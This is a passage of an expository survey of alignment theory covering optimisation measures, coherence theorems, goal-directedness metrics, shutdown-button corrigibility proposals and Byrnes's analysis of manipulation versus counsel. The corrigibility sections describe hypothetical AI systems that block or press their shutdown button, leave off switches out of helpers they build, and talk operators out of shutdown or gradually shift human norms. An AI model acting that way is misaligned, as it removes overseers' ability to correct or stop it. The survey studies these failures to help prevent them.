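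Altair now thinks that utility was the wrong place to start. In his *draft introduction to optimization* (2023), a system optimises when its state moves up some ordering over time. A space probe rolling to the bottom of a crater and evolution both optimise in this sense, without weighing one gamble against another. Agents are a special kind of optimiser that does need utilities, because they have to choose between gambles. Suppose outcomes A to E run from worst to best. The ordering alone doesn't determine whether an agent should prefer a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D to a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E.

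On this view, Yudkowsky's measure is nearly right, and it is not a defect that the measure does not depend on the sizes of utilities. Altair adds a measure of change, the difference between the scores of two states. If there are eight equally likely states, moving from the fifth best to the second best scores log₂(5/2), or about 1.32 bits.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) replies that an ordering is of limited use even for comparing ordinary optimisers. If chance affects the results, we face the agent's problem with A to E ourselves. If a system runs for a long time, we can't average its states, because an ordering has no averages. Requiring every state to be at least as good as the last would exclude a system that accepts a small setback for a large gain. We could convert the states to bits with Yudkowsky's formula and add them up, but then the best optimiser is just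 the one that maximises total reward. Altair answers that only the latest state matters, which avoids the sum but not the problem with chance.

### Adding up over sequences

Shannon's measure is additive for independent events, and the 2023 team thought a similar condition on a series of optimisation steps was the most promising thing to try next, though they did not work on it. In one version they mentioned, the score for going from one distribution to a third should equal the score for going from the first to a second plus the score for going from the second to the third.

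If we keep strict monotonicity, this version can't produce much that is new. Scores that add up in this way are always differences between two values of a single quantity, as Altair's are, and strict monotonicity requires that quantity to be an increasing function of expected utility.

Requiring scores to add across independent tasks seems more promising. Suppose someone faces two copies of our three-outcome example, cares about the total utility and secures the middle outcome in both. Garrabrant's score is 0.138 bits for one copy and 0.260 for the pair, which is less than double. With the divergence reversed, one copy scores 0.123 bits and the pair scores exactly twice that. So this condition would at least help to choose the direction of the divergence. But even the reversed score doesn't generally add when the tasks differ, because the least disturbance can make up for a shortfall in one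 task with a gain in the other.

### A logarithm for value

The most ambitious recent imitation of Shannon is about value. Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, considers an agent that divides a resource, such as computing time, among several activities. Each activity has a weight that reflects its importance to the agent's goal. The theory has three axioms:

- Diminishing returns: each extra unit spent on an activity adds less value than the one before.
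- Additivity: the values of activities that don't interact add up.
- Scale invariance: changing the unit of the resource changes total value only by a constant that is the same for every division.

The third axiom means that v(λe) − v(e), where v(e) is the value of spending e on one activity, depends only on λ. Only a logarithm has this property, so the total value is the sum of k log e over the activities, where k is an activity's weight. Suppose an agent has 12 hours for two activities with weights 2 and 1. The best division is proportional to the weights, 8 hours and 4 hours. Using natural logarithms, its value is 5.55, compared with 5.38 for an equal split. Counting in minutes instead of hours adds 12.28 to both values, so the difference between them stays the same.

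The uniqueness result depends almost entirely on scale invariance, and the exact form of that condition is hard to defend. Someone could equally accept that changing the unit may multiply all values by a constant, since that doesn't affect any choice either. Square roots and other powers between 0 and 1 then qualify too. With square roots, the best division is 9.6 hours and 2.4 hours. The logarithm also assigns a value of minus infinity to an agent that spends nothing on an activity, even a trivial one. As in the theorems about utility, the weights remain free, so the theory doesn't determine what the agent's goal should be.

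Qian supports the logarithm with a second argument. If an agent reinvests its resource every round, its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the factor by which the resource grows each round. Suppose we bet on a fair coin, a winning stake doubles, and we have a tip that is right 90% of the time. The best strategy puts 90% of the budget on the tipped side and 10% on the other. The budget grows by a factor of 1.8 nine times in ten and falls to 0.2 of its size otherwise, so the average logarithm is 0.531 bits. That equals the mutual information between the tip and the coin. Qian credits this result to John Kelly and others.

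Qian concedes that the two arguments are "kin rather than independent", because scale invariance is a static version of compounding, and that their agreement only checks the form of the law. Yet Qian still claims in an appendix that they share no premises. The concession is more accurate, because both arguments assume that what matters about a resource is the factor by which it changes.

Qian also tested the betting result on ten language models and three kinds of task. The growth the models' answers would have earned rose by 0.935 for each unit of mutual information, close to the predicted 1. The test supports the result about information but not the axioms, and nobody has independently replicated it. The theory excludes all-or-nothing goals because they violate diminishing returns.

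### Other recent attempts

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) looks for a measure of a person's power, in bits, that an AI system could protect. It starts from a number C for each possible goal, which measures how well the person can attain it. The first four axioms show only that power is F(Σ f(C)), where F and f can be any continuous increasing functions. A fifth axiom favours reliability and makes f curve upwards. A sixth requires that scaling down all abilities by the same factor never changes a ranking. This restricts f to raising C to an exponent greater than 1, but doesn't determine the exponent. Different exponents can rank the same two sets of abilities differently. With an exponent of 2, one goal with an ability of 1 gives a higher total than two goals with 0.7 each (1 against 0.98). With an exponent of 1.5, the two goals give the higher total (1.17 against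 1).

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats optimisation pressure as a setting that controls how far the agent may depart from the policies it would choose if it knew nothing about the reward. If the pressure is low enough, optimising even a crude reward can improve on current performance. The setting is close to Garrabrant's idea of disturbance, but it is meant to limit optimisation rather than measure it.

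Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove results about optimisation without a unique measure of it. They define an optimiser as any rule that turns a default distribution into a new one, given a target and a level of power. With zero power, the distribution stays the same. As power rises, the expected value of the target never falls, and as power grows without limit, probability concentrates on the highest-value states and the expected value approaches the maximum.

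Many rules qualify. One multiplies each state's default probability by e^(power × value) and rescales the results to sum to 1. In our three-outcome example, a power of 0.1 under this rule raises expected utility from 2.33 to 2.61. Another rule always picks the best outcome when power is above zero, which raises expected utility to 4. So we can't interpret a power of 0.1 without knowing the rule.

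The main results don't require us to know the amount of optimisation. Suppose an agent controls two railway switches, and people value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, with the last causing two trains to crash. If training gives the agent the right values for the first three settings but a value of 1 for the crash, every optimiser with these values ends up causing the crash as its power grows. Cross and colleagues prove that whenever people consider no state perfect, a training process that can leave even one state with the wrong value can produce an agent like this.

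## Do goals, corrigibility and manipulation have a uniqueness theorem?

All the measures of optimisation require a goal, but the makers of a trained AI system may not know what its goal is, or whether it has one. Some alignment researchers have argued that whether it has one can be settled mathematically, because a sufficiently capable system must act as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function.

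### The argument from sure losses

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* extends the argument for transitivity, in which Anna loses money by trading instruments in a circle. It starts from circular preferences like hers and uses them to explain why we should expect an advanced AI to reason with probabilities and utilities, even though nobody has seen such a system.

Elliott Thornley, who rejects the argument, sets it out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He calls a strategy dominated if some other strategy is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument then has three steps:

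1. Coherence theorems show that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose dominated strategies.
3. Therefore we will be able to represent them as maximising expected utility.

People who use the argument often add that such systems will probably seek power and resources and resist being shut down.

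### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah objects in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that the conclusion is almost empty, because any system maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the history in which it behaves exactly as it did and 0 to every other history. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the point with a creature that only twitches. Anna's circular trades are also optimal if she wants to trade in circles.

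If a robot makes three yes-or-no choices, there are eight possible histories and 40,320 ways to rank them from best to worst. Watching the robot once rules out only the rankings that don't put the actual history first, leaving 5,040 that fit its behavior. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives a unique utility scale only if we already know the agent's preferences between all lotteries.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the original argument technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to restore a connection is to compare description lengths. "Win at chess" is far shorter than a list of a chess program's moves, whereas the twitching creature's utility function has to contain every twitch. This measure makes goal-directedness a matter of degree, and like Kolmogorov complexity, it is defined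 only up to an arbitrary constant.

Another reply is that training should remove the habit of wasting effort by running in circles, because developers grade AI systems on results and the habit lowers the grade. But this prediction rests on how people train AI systems, not on a theorem. If pupils playing a stock-market game cared only about making a price read 666, they would make terrible trades and players who wanted money would profit from them, but the mathematics would not require the pupils to want money.

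Theorems do have some content if we assume that the system cares only about how things end. *A simple toy coherence theorem* considers a deterministic world in which only the state at a final time has value. Suppose a robot can end up with either tea or coffee wherever it starts, and it ends with tea if it starts in the kitchen and coffee if it starts in the hall. No strict preference between the two drinks fits this behaviour. Indifference does, but if every final state has the same value, every policy is optimal. The theorem assumes that only the final state matters, which Shah says the general argument does not assume.

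### An egg and a wedding album

Thornley objects to the first step. He reviews the theorems people cite for it and finds that none supports it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey proved results about preferences that satisfy certain axioms, and their theorems don't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that someone with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does link undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

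The conclusion therefore depends on completeness. Suppose Anna can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still can't choose after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

There is a money pump for this case too. Anna swaps the egg for the album, since she doesn't prefer the egg. Later she swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar, since she doesn't prefer the album to that either, and ends up strictly worse off than when she started. But her preferences don't require her to make both swaps, and she can avoid the loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, she refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album.

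The rule never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what trades are coming and can plan ahead. Suppose the rule forbids B because she turned down something better, A, and the only alternative, C, is worse than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. She would have seen that both options ahead were worse than A, and kept A. Thornley adds that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms, the most careful ones available, assume completeness.

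Some critics replied that "coherence theorems" can mean any theorems relevant to coherence, and that theorems about agents with complete preferences are still informative. Both points are fair, but neither gives us a reason to expect complete preferences. A better reply is that, within this run of trades, the rule makes Anna behave exactly as though she preferred the album. Her lack of a preference shows only over several runs, because she may keep the egg tomorrow.

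*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will...*, a later critique, uses the same rule and adds the example of chess programs, which play at a superhuman level but consider only legal moves and never try to hack the game or insult their opponent. Systems can evidently be very capable without having preferences about everything. But chess has a small, closed set of actions, and whether this is also true of systems that act in the wider world is an open question.

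### A measure of goal-directedness

If theorems don't tell us which systems have goals, we could try to measure how goal-directed a system is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. The goal-based prediction uses the Boltzmann-rational agent from the discussion of reward functions, with its reliability set to the value that predicts best.

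Suppose a robot faces two doors, and a sign shows which one hides a prize. If the robot always opens the right door, assuming it wants the prize saves 1 bit per choice. The saving is 0.278 bits per choice if the robot is right 80% of the time, and zero if it is right half the time.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score

- doesn't change when we change the zero or unit of the utility function;
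- is never negative and has a maximum set by the number of options;
- is zero for a goal that the system's choices can't affect.

These requirements are sensible, but they don't single out the measure, and the paper contains no uniqueness theorem. We could instead count how much the assumption improves our chance of guessing the robot's choice, and that score also has all three properties. For the robot that is right 80% of the time, the improvement is 0.3.

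The score also depends on how we divide up the actions. If we count opening the wrong door gently and opening it roughly as two options, and the robot does each 10% of the time, its score rises from 0.278 to 0.663 bits, although it finds the prize as often as before. Shah's problem returns if we don't know the goal and search for the utility function that gives the highest score. If we allow utilities over whole histories, every system that behaves predictably gets the maximum.

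### Wishes for a shutdown button

Corrigibility has a well-known list of conditions. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues wanted systems that tolerate correction, don't deceive their programmers, help to repair broken safety measures and preserve people's ability to correct them. To make the problem precise, they narrowed it to a shutdown button and looked for a utility function under which a system

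- shuts down if someone presses the button;
- has no incentive to prevent the pressing;
- has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone to press it;
- builds only other systems that also obey the button;
- otherwise does its normal job.

Their main candidate was to compensate the system for being shut down. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for finishing its errands and 2 for stopping safely when Anna presses the button. It would gain 8 by blocking the button. If we add 8 to its reward whenever she presses the button, it gets 10 either way and has no reason to interfere.

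But a robot that expects 10 either way plans as though the button didn't exist. If it builds a helper, and giving the helper an off switch would lower its expected value by 0.1, it leaves the switch out. It also won't give up any value to repair its own broken button. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of their proposals met all the conditions. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) separates several goals that such compensation can serve. One is to make an agent behave as if some event would never happen, and another is to let it pass from one kind of behaviour to another without caring in advance whether the change happens. The first is useful for some purposes, but it also leads the robot to leave out the helper's off switch.

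Thornley later proved theorems about why the problem is hard. If an agent has complete preferences and meets some further conditions that look harmless, it will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button, even if that means giving up something else it values. As with Kleinberg's clustering theorem, one can avoid this result by dropping a condition, and Thornley drops completeness. His agents have preferences only between futures of the same length, with a gap between any two of different lengths, so they have no reason to give anything up for a later shutdown.

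*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* proposes a way to train such agents. An agent plays a series of episodes, and its reward for an episode shrinks with each earlier episode in which it chose the same length. Suppose there are two episodes and two lengths, the best reward for either length is 1, and repeating a length multiplies the reward by 0.9. An agent that always chooses the long episode earns 1.9. It would earn 2 by alternating, but it can't tell which episode it is in. The best it can do is choose the length by tossing a coin and then do as well as possible for that length, which earns 1.95 on average.

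In a 2025 paper on what he calls POST-agents, Thornley proved that preferences of this kind, together with other conditions, imply that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Of the results on corrigibility, this comes closest to a representation theorem, because it derives a formula from conditions on preferences. But it covers only the timing of shutdown, so an agent could meet the conditions and still lie to its operators.

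In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi gives an agent five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch within their reach, telling the truth, having few side effects, and doing its task. He proves that the agent is corrigible in a formal model of the shutdown decision, and that small errors in learning the goals make violations only slightly more likely. These results don't show that every design meeting the same conditions must look like this one, and nobody has derived the goals or their order from anything simpler.

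None of these results characterises corrigibility. The 2015 list is still a list of desired properties, and the later theorems concern only parts of it. The most recent attempt to define the power that people should keep, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, leaves open the value of an exponent that can change the ranking.

### The line between informing and manipulating

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues that there is a deeper obstacle, which is that a definition of corrigibility must distinguish informing someone from manipulating them. An AI that wants to avoid being shut down can disable the button or talk its operator out of pressing it, and people count both as failures of corrigibility. But if the AI has a good reason for staying on, we want it to tell the operator. Definitions of helpfulness and empowerment need the same distinction.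 Otherwise, an AI could "empower" Anna to reach all her goals by persuading her to adopt easier ones.

The May 2026 post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* traces the everyday line between counsel and manipulation to a mistaken picture of free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we say that the pressing was really Bob's doing. We follow the chain of causes back to somebody's will and stop there, as if the will had no causes of its own. But all desires have causes. A hormone makes us hungry, for example. The better an AI can predict a person, the less sense it makes to ask whether a choice was truly hers. We also tend to say "counsel" when we like the result and "manipulation" when we don't.

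This shows that the everyday idea is confused, not that no better one exists. Byrnes notes himself that many ideas from intuitive physics correspond, imperfectly, to quantities in real physics. He therefore looks for a replacement, and finds a fault in each candidate:

| Proposed sign of manipulation | Byrnes's objection |
|---|---|
| The person's goals differ from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing | Learning a true fact can change goals too |
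| The AI moves her away from what she would conclude after unlimited reflection | Reflection may have no definite result, and he doesn't know how to train an AI to care about it |
| She no longer reaches predictable ends by unpredictable means | A brainwashed person can pursue her new goal very cleverly |
| The AI aims at what she ends up wanting | A good teacher also aims to change what people believe, and beliefs affect desires |
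| The conversation has an unusually large effect on the world | Good advice can have a large effect too |
| People would judge the conversation to be bad | An AI could gradually shift their judgment |

Max Harms, who proposed the first test in 2024, called it a stopgap and acknowledged that he had no formal way to separate the two kinds of influence. He also answered Byrnes's criticism, and Byrnes added a note saying he may have overstated it.

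The last row worries Byrnes most. Suppose an AI strongly wants some outcome and also wants to follow human norms. It could move the norms towards the outcome in small steps, each acceptable by the standards at the time, and think of the whole process as giving helpful advice. People do this too, and he points out that the famous book is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, not *How to Manipulate People*. He guesses that none of these concepts has a True Name, or at least not one that is useful for alignment.

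### Are human values messy, or only badly described?

Byrnes's objections all arise because people's long-term goals aren't fixed. This difficulty has a mathematical version. If Anna picks coffee, she may want coffee and choose well, or she may want tea and always choose wrongly. Her behaviour depends on both her goals and how she chooses, and any goals can lead to any behaviour given some way of choosing. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because the simplest ones tend to be useless, such as that she wants whatever she does, or that she wants nothing and acts by reflex. We have to add assumptions about which of her choices are mistakes, and we can't get those from her behaviour.

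Someone who thinks values are less messy can reply that a good model of people needs a concept of values anyway. Knowing the correct answer to a sum helps predict the errors pupils will make. Similarly, an AI that predicts people's attempts to say what they value may need a concept of what they are trying to say. This reply works only if there is an answer that their attempts approximate.

In a comment on Byrnes's post, Wentworth argues that corrigibility is natural. A general intelligence solves problems by breaking them into smaller ones. If the part working on one subgoal could improve its results by taking over the other parts, the system would keep wrecking its own plans. A working intelligence must therefore have some restriction that stops its parts from manipulating one another, and Wentworth guesses that this restriction has a natural form. He admits that the argument doesn't identify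 the restriction.

Byrnes doubts that minds have separate parts of this kind. Someone who needs to dry a sweater in ten minutes before going out doesn't shrink it on the highest heat, because she still remembers that she wants to look nice. Wentworth answered that people often forget the larger aim. Another commenter pointed out that the puzzle remains even if we work on one thing at a time. Someone who needs to buy food may set a reminder for her later self, but she won't make herself vomit so that her later self is hungrier and buys more. We don't have a theory of why she influences her later self in some ways and not in others.

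A related suggestion is to ask whether a person regards a change in her views as legitimate. Many people would refuse heroin even though they know they would want more of it afterwards, but would welcome the opinions they would reach by studying a question. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, under which we should trust our future opinions, expresses the second attitude, with exceptions such as opinions formed while drunk or deceived. This is a better place to draw the line, because it depends on the person's own view of how she changes. But it doesn't settle which changes are legitimate, and the answer may be as complicated as human values.

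Byrnes's view would gain support if every new definition needed a special clause for each awkward case, or if people in different cultures drew the line in different places. He cites evidence that people outside Western societies have rather different intuitions about free will and responsibility. But physicists found temperature even though people had different intuitions about heat.

Wentworth's argument can be tested on systems engineers already build, in which several AI agents divide up a task. If he is right, systems that work well should end up with the same restrictions on how one agent may influence another, even if their designs differ, and those restrictions should forbid what we call manipulation even in cases the designers didn't consider. If each system needs its own patches, Byrnes is probably right. To test human values, one could give people the same arguments in different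 orders. If they reach the same conclusions whatever the order, "what she would want on reflection" refers to something definite. If the order determines their conclusions, the person who chooses it also determines their values.
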